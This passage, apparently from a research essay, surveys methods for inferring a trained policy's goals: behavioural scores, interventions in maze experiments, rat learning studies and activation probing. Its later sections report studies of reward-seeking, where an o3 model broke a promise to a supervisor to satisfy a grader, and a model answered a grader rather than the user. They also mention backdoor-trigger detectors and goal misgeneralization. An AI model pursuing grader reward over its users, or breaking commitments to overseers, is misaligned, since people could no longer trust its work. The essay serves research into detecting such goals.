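The scores distinguish mice with different goals only to the extent that those goals lead to different behaviour in the trials. When the cheese is on the left in 2 per cent of trials, the wrong goal still scores almost as high as the right one.

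A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for "cheese", because knowing where the cheese is predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues designed the score so that rescaling the utilities, even multiplying them by −1, doesn't change it. To distinguish seeking from avoiding, they suggest making the score negative if the policy achieves less utility than random behaviour would. The mouse that runs away then scores −0.69. A comparison of two policies' goals needs this sign, because seeking something and avoiding it are opposite goals.

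The score handles differences in style well if the observer fixes the candidate goal in advance. Suppose mice A and B have exactly eight steps to reach the cheese on the training grid, with four options at each step. Of the 65,536 possible sequences, 70 reach it. The best model policy chooses among these 70 at random, so each mouse scores log(65,536/70), or 6.84, for "cheese". Their scores are equal because the score treats the choice between up and right as something the goal doesn't explain.

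This advantage disappears if the observer searches for the utility function with the highest score. Adding a slight preference for the left edge makes A's route the only optimal one and raises A's score to log 65,536, or 11.09. A slight preference for the bottom edge does the same for B. MacDermott and colleagues saw this effect in a small grid world when they increased the number of rewarded squares from one to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell because more policies did well on that reward. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, which a narrower goal predicted better. The utility function that best predicts behaviour may therefore not describe the goal correctly, as was also the case with goals that carry extra conditions.

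The score also can't always distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect some final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, an agent that can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow will score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. The proof doesn't cover a key that an agent must fetch to reach its reward, because the steps the agent takes after picking up the key also affect the reward.

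Computing the score requires a record of behaviour and the ability to run other policies in the environment. The result applies only to the situations in which the policy ran. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and then spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the environment might separate true goals from those that fit the behaviour only in one set of conditions.

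### Inferring beliefs as well as desires

A reward function can't represent an agent's mistaken beliefs. If a mouse stays away from cheese because it thinks the way is blocked, an observer who assumes the mouse knows the grid will infer that it dislikes cheese. Bayesian inverse planning, an older approach, treats beliefs and desires as separate unknowns and weighs combinations of them by how well they explain each step the agent takes.

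*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version as a benchmark. This version assumes that the probability of a step falls exponentially with the distance that would remain to the goal. Suppose an observer thinks a mouse on the 5 by 5 grid is equally likely to be heading for the top-right or the bottom-right corner, and that each extra unit of distance divides a step's probability by e. A mouse heading for the top right is equally likely to start by going up or right, but one heading for the bottom right starts by going up with a probability of only 0.12. If the mouse goes up, the observer's probability that it is heading for the top right rises from 50 to 81 per cent.

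Doering and colleagues' own method trains a neural network to make such inferences. Simulated pedestrians walk between 24 places of six kinds. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network receives ten of the pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current walk. If a pedestrian used to visit a café often and has stopped, the network can treat this as evidence that the pedestrian thinks the café is closed, not that they no longer like coffee.

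The network predicted destinations better than one that saw only the current walk. It stores its estimates of preferences and beliefs separately, so Doering and colleagues could also edit them. When they swapped in a preference for another kind of place, the network predicted destinations of that kind. When they marked a place as closed, the network became less likely to predict it, though this effect was less straightforward. Because the edits change only the network's estimates of the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, they show what it has learned about how beliefs and desires lead to action in the simulation.

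The method makes strong assumptions, which Doering and colleagues set out. It assumes that agents act on beliefs and desires, and that every possible belief and desire is on a list drawn up beforehand. It also assumes that an agent has one goal per walk, takes nearly the shortest route to it and doesn't change its beliefs on the way, and that nothing outside the model affects both what the agent wants and what it believes. The network learned from simulated pedestrians whose true preferences and beliefs were known, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would have been enough to identify those preferences and beliefs.

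Trained policies meet few of these conditions. Nobody has a collection of networks labelled with their true goals to learn from, and a policy that takes stylistic detours breaks the assumption about short routes. The most important condition is the list of desires. The pedestrians' destinations are fixed places, so a network that learned from them would have a label for the top-right corner but none for cheese that moves. It would label mouse A as wanting the top-right corner one day and the bottom-right corner the next.

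## Intervening on single features of the environment

Moving the cheese changes which cell mouse A walks to, while putting a wall across its path changes only its route to the cheese. This suggests a third criterion, that a feature belongs to a policy's goal if moving, removing or devaluing that feature alone changes the policy's behaviour as the goal predicts.

A mouse that seeks cheese should follow it when it moves, go to another piece when someone takes the nearest one away, and lose interest if cheese becomes worthless to it. A mouse that stood still whenever someone moved the cheese would also have changed its behaviour, but that wouldn't suggest it wants cheese. The experimenter has to change one feature at a time, because if they move the cheese and enlarge the grid together, they can't tell which change the mouse responded to.

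### Why watching is not enough

The cheese and the corner coincide on the training grid, so each walk to the corner is equally likely whether the mouse seeks the cheese or the corner. An observer who starts with even odds will still have even odds after a thousand walks. Moving the cheese separates the two targets. If the mouse then reaches the target it seeks in 99 per cent of trials and the other target in 1 per cent, one trial in which it goes to the cheese raises the odds that it seeks cheese to 99 to 1. A second such trial raises them to 9,801 to 1.

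An observer could instead wait for levels in which the cheese happens to be elsewhere, but those levels may also differ in other ways, such as being larger or having more walls. If the experimenter chooses the cheese's position at random, it has no systematic connection with anything else in the level, so any systematic difference in the mouse's behaviour between positions must be caused by the position itself.

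Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, demonstrated this with two agents in a T-shaped maze whose floor is either grass or sand. An agent starts at the foot of the T and earns a reward for picking up a pill at the end of one arm. The episode ends when the agent reaches the end of either arm. One agent had trained in mazes where the floor type always indicated which arm held the pill, and the other had trained on every combination of floor type and pill location.

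The researchers first watched both agents in mazes with the original pairing of floor and pill, and both almost always found the pill. They then picked one of these mazes at random, randomly decided whether to move the pill to the other arm, let the agent finish and recorded where it ended up. They also randomised the floor to see whether the agents followed it. They estimated the probabilities below from 1,000 runs.

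| What the researchers did | Outcome counted | Agent trained with matching floor | Agent trained on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, pill on the left | Went left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Watched, pill on the right | Went right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Put the pill on the left | Went left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Put the pill on the right | Went right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Set the floor to one type | Went to the side it had indicated | 0.996 | 0.515 |
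| Set the floor to the other type | Went to the side it had indicated | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Two formulas show why the results of watching and intervening differ. In both, the sum runs over the two types of floor, f:

P(left | pill seen on left) = Σ P(left | f, pill on left) × P(f | pill on left)

P(left | pill put on left) = Σ P(left | f, pill on left) × P(f)

In the original mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum includes only that floor. In the second sum, each floor has a weight of one half. An agent that follows the floor almost always goes left on one floor and almost never on the other, so its second sum is about one half.

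Moving the pill was enough to show that the first agent did not follow it. To find out what the agent followed instead, someone had to think of the floor as a possible cue. That was easy in this maze, but Déletang and colleagues warn that the real cue can be much harder to find.

### Rats that learn a place or a turn

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) recounts a dispute in the 1940s and 1950s over what a rat learns when it is trained to find food in a maze. Clark Hull and his followers held that it learns responses, such as turning right at a junction, while Edward Tolman held that it learns where things are and uses this knowledge to reach them.

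In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested rats in a cross-shaped maze, starting them sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. One group always found food in the same arm, so they had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the second group, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. The first group learned much faster, and the experimenters concluded that rats learn to head for a place more easily than they learn to repeat a turn.

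That experiment compared how quickly rats learn two different tasks. Later researchers tested what a rat learns from a single task that it could solve either way. The rat always starts from the north and always finds food in the west arm, so turning right always takes it west. After training, the experimenter starts the rat from the south. A rat that has learned the place turns left into the west arm, while a rat that has learned the turn goes right into the east arm.

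Both results occurred. Rats tended to go to the place if they could see many landmarks around the maze, and to repeat the turn if they could see few, had trained for a long time or were under stress. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues they have, and are not by nature place learners or turn learners. Such a test therefore shows how an animal, or a policy, behaves after a certain amount of training in certain surroundings.

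Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, gave rats the test on the eighth and sixteenth days of training. Without an injection, the rats went to the place on the eighth day but repeated the turn on the sixteenth. Other rats received an injection of lidocaine before the tests, an anaesthetic that temporarily switched off one brain region. Rats with the caudate nucleus switched off still went to the place on the sixteenth day. The rats therefore still knew where the food was on that day, even though their behaviour didn't show it without the injection. Such a test shows which disposition controls behaviour at the time, and a policy that fails it may still have the other disposition.

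Another limit is that an intervention can separate two explanations only if they predict different behaviour after it. In an early version of the test, the only landmark was a reflective disc outside the maze, and the experimenters moved the disc instead of the rat's starting point. Most rats ignored the disc and made their usual turn. Goodman points out that even a rat that followed the disc might have learned only to run towards it, which is also a response.

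### Swapping objects and spoiling food

A rat that goes to the west arm may want the food, or it may just be returning to that arm, as mouse C returns to its corner. Starting the rat from the south does not show which explanation is right, because it would go west in either case.

An experimenter can separate an object from its place by swapping it with another object. The psychologist Amanda Woodward did this in 1998 to study how infants interpret a reach. Infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys until they lost interest, and then the toys changed places. Infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and grasped the new toy than when it went to the new place and grasped the old toy. This suggests they had expected the hand to go for the same toy. Infants who had watched a rod touch the toy did not show this pattern. Woodward's results concern what infants expect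 of a person, so they are not evidence that those expectations are right. But her two test events match what mice A and C do when the cheese moves. A goes to the cheese in its new place, and C goes to the old place.

Another approach is to leave the object where it is and make it worthless. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while a second kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. When the lever was available again, the rats averse to the earned food pressed it less than the others. Pressing produced no food during this test, so the rats could not have learned to press less by tasting the food after a press. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. Adams later found that rats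 with much longer training kept pressing despite the aversion, as if pressing had become a habit.

Devaluation is harder to apply to a trained network. If the network's weights are fixed and the value of cheese is not among its inputs, changing the reward for cheese after training does not change its behavior. Mouse A would keep walking to the cheese even if reaching it now gave a negative reward. This doesn't show that cheese was never A's goal, because the change did not make cheese less attractive to A. Devaluation is informative only for a policy that can register the new value and use it, such as a program that plans with an up-to-date reward function or a language model that can read about the change.

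### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. The ice is slippery, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

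| Probability of moving as chosen (p) | Probability that cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to learn p and q, will change its choice whenever the last column changes. A mouse with a habit of going right will choose right in every row. A third mouse might choose whichever side usually has the cheese and ignore the ice. It would respond to q but not to p, so moving the cheese alone would not distinguish it from the first mouse.

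The mouse has to know about the change, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards, because the system can only take the earlier ones into account. An ordinary thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the reinforcement learning process that produced it is.

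This test cannot distinguish mouse A from mouse C when it is applied to the training process. If the cheese had been somewhere else during training, the same process would have taught both mice to go there. Comparing the trained mice requires changes that they can detect with their existing weights. A fixed rule that takes the cheese's position as an input can still respond when someone moves the cheese.

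### Outcomes that an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines which outcomes an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

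In the full definition, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. It intends the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. U is the agent's utility. The definition also allows the agent to intend an outcome only in some circumstances, because an outcome may sometimes come about by luck.

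Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 behind a locked door. Reaching the reward takes ten steps if the agent fetches the key first and four if it walks there directly. If γ is 0.9, fetching the key earns 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and walking directly earns nothing because the door is locked. If the door were guaranteed to be open, walking directly would earn 0.9³, or 0.73. This is more than 0.39, so the agent intends to open the door. Now suppose fetching the key also makes a floorboard creak. Walking directly would still earn nothing if the creak were guaranteed, so the creak is a side effect.

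Both means and final goals count as intended here. To separate them, an experimenter can guarantee the later outcome and see whether the agent still pursues the earlier one. For example, if an agent keeps fetching a key after the door is open, or after it already has the reward, it is pursuing the key for some other reason.

Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on behaviour, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally after every intervention and keeps its old policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition can easily fail. If mouse A is certain to get the cheese wherever it walks, every route is equally good, so A may still walk up the left edge as usual. An experimenter should therefore penalise the usual action,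 so that an agent with nothing left to gain from it will stop.

They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. When they instructed the model to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already said the word, but carried on if the user had said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana". We would expect this if the model treated "monkey" as a means to "banana", although the prompt had stated both the goal and the means.

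### A key without a door

Déletang and colleagues studied a similar case in agents trained with reinforcement learning. The reward lay behind a door, and the room contained a key. One agent had trained in rooms where the door was sometimes open, and the other only in rooms where it was closed. When the researchers closed the door, both agents took the key in 99.8 per cent of runs. When they opened it, the first agent took the key in 51.3 per cent of runs and the second in 99.6 per cent.

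The second agent still collected the reward as reliably as the first, so an observer who looked only at success would have missed the difference. Because the agent and the key started in random places, the agent kept getting the key by different routes after the key had stopped being useful. This fits the definition of a goal as an outcome that a policy keeps bringing about by changed means. But fetching the key had never been a mistake in training, and the detour through the room was short. To find out how much the agent favours the key, a researcher could move the key progressively farther away while the door stands open, and record the distance at which the agent stops fetching it.

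The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested is a weaker case. In the grids without a door, it took the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. However, 97.2 per cent of its moves there were optimal, so mistaken moves towards the key made up only about 2 per cent of all moves. The 75 per cent figure is probably based on fewer than a hundred mistaken moves, since there were 100 runs of at most 30 moves each. A mistaken move could also bring the model closer to the key by chance about half the time.

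Other results suggest that the key had an effect. Arghal and colleagues had already mirrored, rotated and transposed ordinary grids and swapped the start with the target. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so it was not sensitive to every change in the grid. In the grid with two equally short paths, they compared each run with a run on an identical grid without the key. The routes overlapped by only 66 per cent on average. With the key present, 76.0 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 74.3 per cent without it, but the model reached the target less often.

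Arghal and colleagues call the useless key an "implicit goal", meaning a goal-like object that has no value for the task. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always suppress this association. That could describe a leftover goal or a distraction, and the two make different predictions:

- If the model has a leftover goal of getting keys, it should go around obstacles to reach one, accept longer detours, and lose interest in the spot once it has the key.
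- If the key is a distraction, its pull should fade with distance, and another conspicuous symbol might attract the model just as well.
- If the model thinks the key may turn out to be useful, telling it plainly that the grid has no doors should stop it.

The experiments did not include these tests. The model usually left the useless key alone, so it probably did not have a strong goal of getting keys. Distraction, or a mistaken guess that the key might be needed, better explains the cases where it did not. The evidence for a leftover goal is much stronger for the agent that Déletang and colleagues trained only with closed doors.

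### Changing a belief instead of an object

Some possible goals don't involve an object that an experimenter can move. For example, a language model trained with reinforcement learning may have learned to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals lead to the same answers.

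In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated these goals by changing what a model believes about the grader. In their example of reward-seeking, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

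A test that states the grader's wishes in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes using further training to change what the model believes the grader or the users prefer. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, that treated an invented fact about these preferences as true. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the trained model could not simply copy the behaviour.

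Changing one belief at a time did not work. If a model starts using list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, after learning that the grader prefers them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted comprehensions to please them.

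The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

gap = rate(grader wants them, users don't) − rate(users want them, grader doesn't)

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and near zero for one that ignores both. Højmark and colleagues mostly report it in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent cannot move much further in that direction.

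Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming problems, it identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training. As an independent check, they tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 without that training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2 without it.

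They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

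| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each column, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The two copies of the late version behaved very differently, but the most natural explanation is that both were trying to do what the grader rewards. They are like the two medical AIs that had the same goal but chose different treatments because their beliefs differed. An observer who looked only at the broken promises might wrongly conclude that one copy had honesty as a goal.

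The experiment does not show whether the late version wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate these. Varying another of the model's beliefs could help distinguish them. A model that wants approval only as a means should stop seeking it once it believes that graders can no longer affect anything it cares about, whereas a model that wants approval for its own sake should continue.

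The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than it had before it was given any documents, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies cancels shared effects like this one, but not every side effect. The researchers also did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks before and after they were given the documents. In some settings, the models seldom recalled what they had learned, so a small gap may mean either that a model doesn't care about the grader or that it didn't think of the grader at the time.

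### Changes that do more than intended

An intervention can remove the means that a policy relies on and so make the policy appear to have a different goal. In another maze built by Déletang and colleagues, a patch of grass or sand at the start indicates which end holds the reward. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so it has to keep track of the cue as it walks down a wide corridor. An agent without internal memory solved the task by walking along the wall on the correct side. When the researchers pushed this agent to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in only 10.7 per cent of runs after one cue and 0.4 per cent after the other. It went efficiently to the wrong end, as mouse C does, but only because its position was its record of where the reward was, and the push had changed that position. An agent with internal memory crossed back after the push and reached the correct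 end in 99.6 per cent of runs.

In this case, even the competence test used for CoinRun, which checks whether a policy efficiently reaches some other outcome, gives the wrong answer. A better check is to move the agent before it has seen the cue, or to show it the cue again after the push. If the agent then goes to the correct end, the push affected its information and not its goal.

Loss of skill can be more gradual. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room, then moved the reward. The agent collected it in 98.6 per cent of runs in the south, 71.1 per cent in the west, 50.7 per cent in the east and 23.0 per cent in the north. This decline with distance suggests that the agent was still pursuing the reward but was less able to find it in unfamiliar places. However, the researchers recorded only whether the agent collected the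 reward. If the failed runs all ended in the south, the agent might have been heading south regardless of where the reward was. A test should therefore record where a policy goes as well as whether it succeeds.

Some features can't be changed without changing others. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions, which were for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. By the behavioural definition, it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence also told the model what the instructions were for. The model may not have recognised this before, or the mention of C-4 may have led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. A sentence added to a prompt to change one fact can also change the model's beliefs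 and priorities.

The opposite problem arises when an agent has several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues describe Alice giving to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, when no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 7. If she is certain to look good anyway, the other two benefits are still worth 8, so she donates. Guaranteeing any one benefit doesn't change her choice, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that she wanted none of them. If two are guaranteed, she has only 4 to gain and doesn't donate. Criteria that change one feature at a time can therefore miss part of a goal. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten features have 1,023 combinations.

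### A test for the three mice

These results suggest the following procedure for comparing policies:

1. List the candidate goals and write down where each one predicts the policy will go.
2. Change something that no candidate includes, such as the colour of the floor. If this disrupts the policy, later changes may do so too.
3. Put one candidate feature in random places, keep everything else the same, and record where the policy ends up and how many steps it wastes.
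4. If moving one feature has no effect, change the candidates in combination.
5. Block the policy's usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same outcome.
6. Make any remaining habit cost reward, and increase the cost until the policy gives it up.
7. If the policy passes over an outcome, check that it can detect and reach it.

For the three mice, the candidates are the cheese, the corner and going up first. Changing the floor colour has no effect. When the cheese is placed in a random cell, A and B always reach it by a shortest route. C goes to the top-right corner and runs into the cheese only if it is on the left edge or the top row. Excluding the start and the corner, 7 of the 23 cells are on C's route, so C finds the cheese by accident in about 30 per cent of trials. Only trials with the cheese in one of the other 16 cells can distinguish C from A.

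A stops climbing once it is level with the cheese, so going up first is not its goal. C has to be tested with a blocked route. On an open grid, a mouse that follows the rule "go up if you can, otherwise go right" takes the same steps as C from every cell, wherever the cheese is. It ends in the corner only because the walls stop it there. To tell the two apart, the experimenter puts walls above and to the right of the third cell on the left edge, making a dead end. The mouse that follows the rule walks in and stays there, like James's iron filings under the card. C turns right before the dead end and still reaches the corner in eight steps. This test is valid for a trained network only if it has learned to get around walls, because otherwise it might get stuck whatever its goal.

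The corner itself is hard to move without changing other features. Adding a sixth row and column creates a new top-right corner and turns the old one into an ordinary cell. A mouse that seeks the corner should go to the new one, while a mouse that seeks a fixed position should stop at the old one. But the larger grid also changes the distances and what the mouse sees, so a network trained only on the smaller grid might fail for either reason.

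By this procedure, A and B share a goal. C has a different goal if it can detect the cheese it walks past, which is true by stipulation in the example. If C were a trained network, these tests would not show whether it could detect the cheese, because it would walk to the corner either way.

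## Evidence from inside the network

A trained mouse C would walk past the cheese whether or not it could detect it, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it can. The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between receiving an image and choosing an action. Researchers can record these activations, or change them while the network runs and see what the mouse does.

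Evidence from inside the network might distinguish mouse A from mouse C before anyone moves the cheese. The two mice take the same action in every cell of the training grid, but only A's network has to use the cheese's position.

### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe has a list of weights, w, for each possible answer. It computes a score w·g for each answer, where g is the list of activations, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose a network has two activations, 2 and 1. If the weights are (1, −1) for "cheese on the left" and (−1, 2) for "cheese on the right", the scores are 1 and 0, so the probe outputs "cheese on the left".

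To train a useful probe for A and C, the researcher has to include images with the cheese outside the top right corner and show them to both networks, although the mice don't have to act on them. The cheese is always in that corner in the training grid, so with those images alone, a probe could output "top right" whatever the activations were and always be correct.

Even with varied images, a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, a probe for grammatical categories may only be detecting which word the model is reading (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for language models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Its designers built it from the difference between a model's activations after "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous.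 The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. But its designers think it succeeded because the two kinds of prompt produce very different activations, which many other comparisons would also have separated.

A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites experiments in which probes recovered linguistic properties that a model's task did not require. Mouse C's network could likewise have activations that track the cheese without affecting the mouse's steps, and a probe would then give the same result for C as for A.

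Editing the activations tests whether the network uses them. *Amnesic Probing* removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the main task. Activation patching, explained in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), runs the network on one input with some activations copied from a run on another. A researcher could leave the cheese in the top-right corner and copy in cheese-tracking activations from an image with the cheese in the bottom right. A should then walk to the bottom right, while C should go to the top right as usual. This would tell them apart on the original grid, although finding the right activations would probably still require images with the cheese elsewhere.

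### A network that seeks both cheese and corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a real trained network like these mice. Langosco and colleagues had trained it in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. When this mouse went to the corner, it got near the cheese but often didn't reach it.

Mini and colleagues tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting that it would is right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or from the square where the routes split. They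 conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

They also suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, because the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after accounting for the number of steps. The evidence for this is thinner, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, whereas leaving out the distance between cheese and corner lowered it to 75.9 per cent.

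About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with those from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely action where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

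The effect was small when averaged over every square of a maze. Replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from a randomly chosen maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.88 per cent when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, respectively. Mini and colleagues say the results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's position.

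In another experiment, they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to the target:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mouse's probability of taking each step along the path to the target square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 2.6 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

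Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus those without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, and it usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The edit therefore seems to change what the mouse detects rather than how much it favours cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. They calculated a similar "top-right vector" from the difference in activations between a maze with a path to the extreme top-right corner and one without. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not have the opposite effect.

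Mini and colleagues could change the mouse's response to the cheese and its attraction to the corner separately, and both edits still worked when they made them together. This suggests that the network has at least partly separate mechanisms for the two, even though someone could still say that it has a single goal, such as "cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner". Rajcic and Søgaard's point that a goal can always take another condition applies here too.

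### Goals of different strengths

If a policy can have several goals, two policies may have the same goals but weight them differently. Suppose two mice both value reaching the cheese at 1, but one values reaching the corner at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. The episode ends when a mouse reaches either the cheese or the corner. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the cheese is n steps farther away than the corner, a mouse should go to the cheese when 0.9ⁿ is greater than the value it places on the corner.

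| Extra steps to the cheese (n) | 0.9ⁿ | Mouse that values the corner at 0.5 | Mouse that values the corner at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Cheese | Cheese |
| 2 | 0.81 | Cheese | Cheese |
| 4 | 0.66 | Cheese | Corner |
| 6 | 0.53 | Cheese | Corner |
| 8 | 0.43 | Corner | Corner |

These mice go to different places only when the cheese is three to six steps farther away than the corner. A test with the cheese four steps farther would suggest that one seeks cheese and the other seeks the corner, while tests at two and eight steps farther would find no difference. Reporting the distance at which each mouse switches is more informative. Mouse A, which gives the corner no value, and mouse C, which gives the cheese no value, are the extremes of this scale.

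Mini and colleagues' data on related networks are consistent with this. They repeated the statistical analysis on 13 networks, including the main one. The regions where the cheese was placed during training ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. In every network, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner or more steps away. The size of the effect varied, with coefficients for steps ranging from −0.28 to −1.61. These sizes are unreliable because each analysis used only about 550 mazes and the distances are correlated. The networks also trained on different levels, so the results do not show how much policies with identical training would vary. Like mouse C, two other networks, trained with the cheese in the smallest regions, did not pursue it outside the top-right area.

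### A coin the agent may not represent

The maze network sometimes skips cheese that its activations track, whereas the CoinRun agent, which runs past the coin to the end of the level, may not represent the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in such an agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*.

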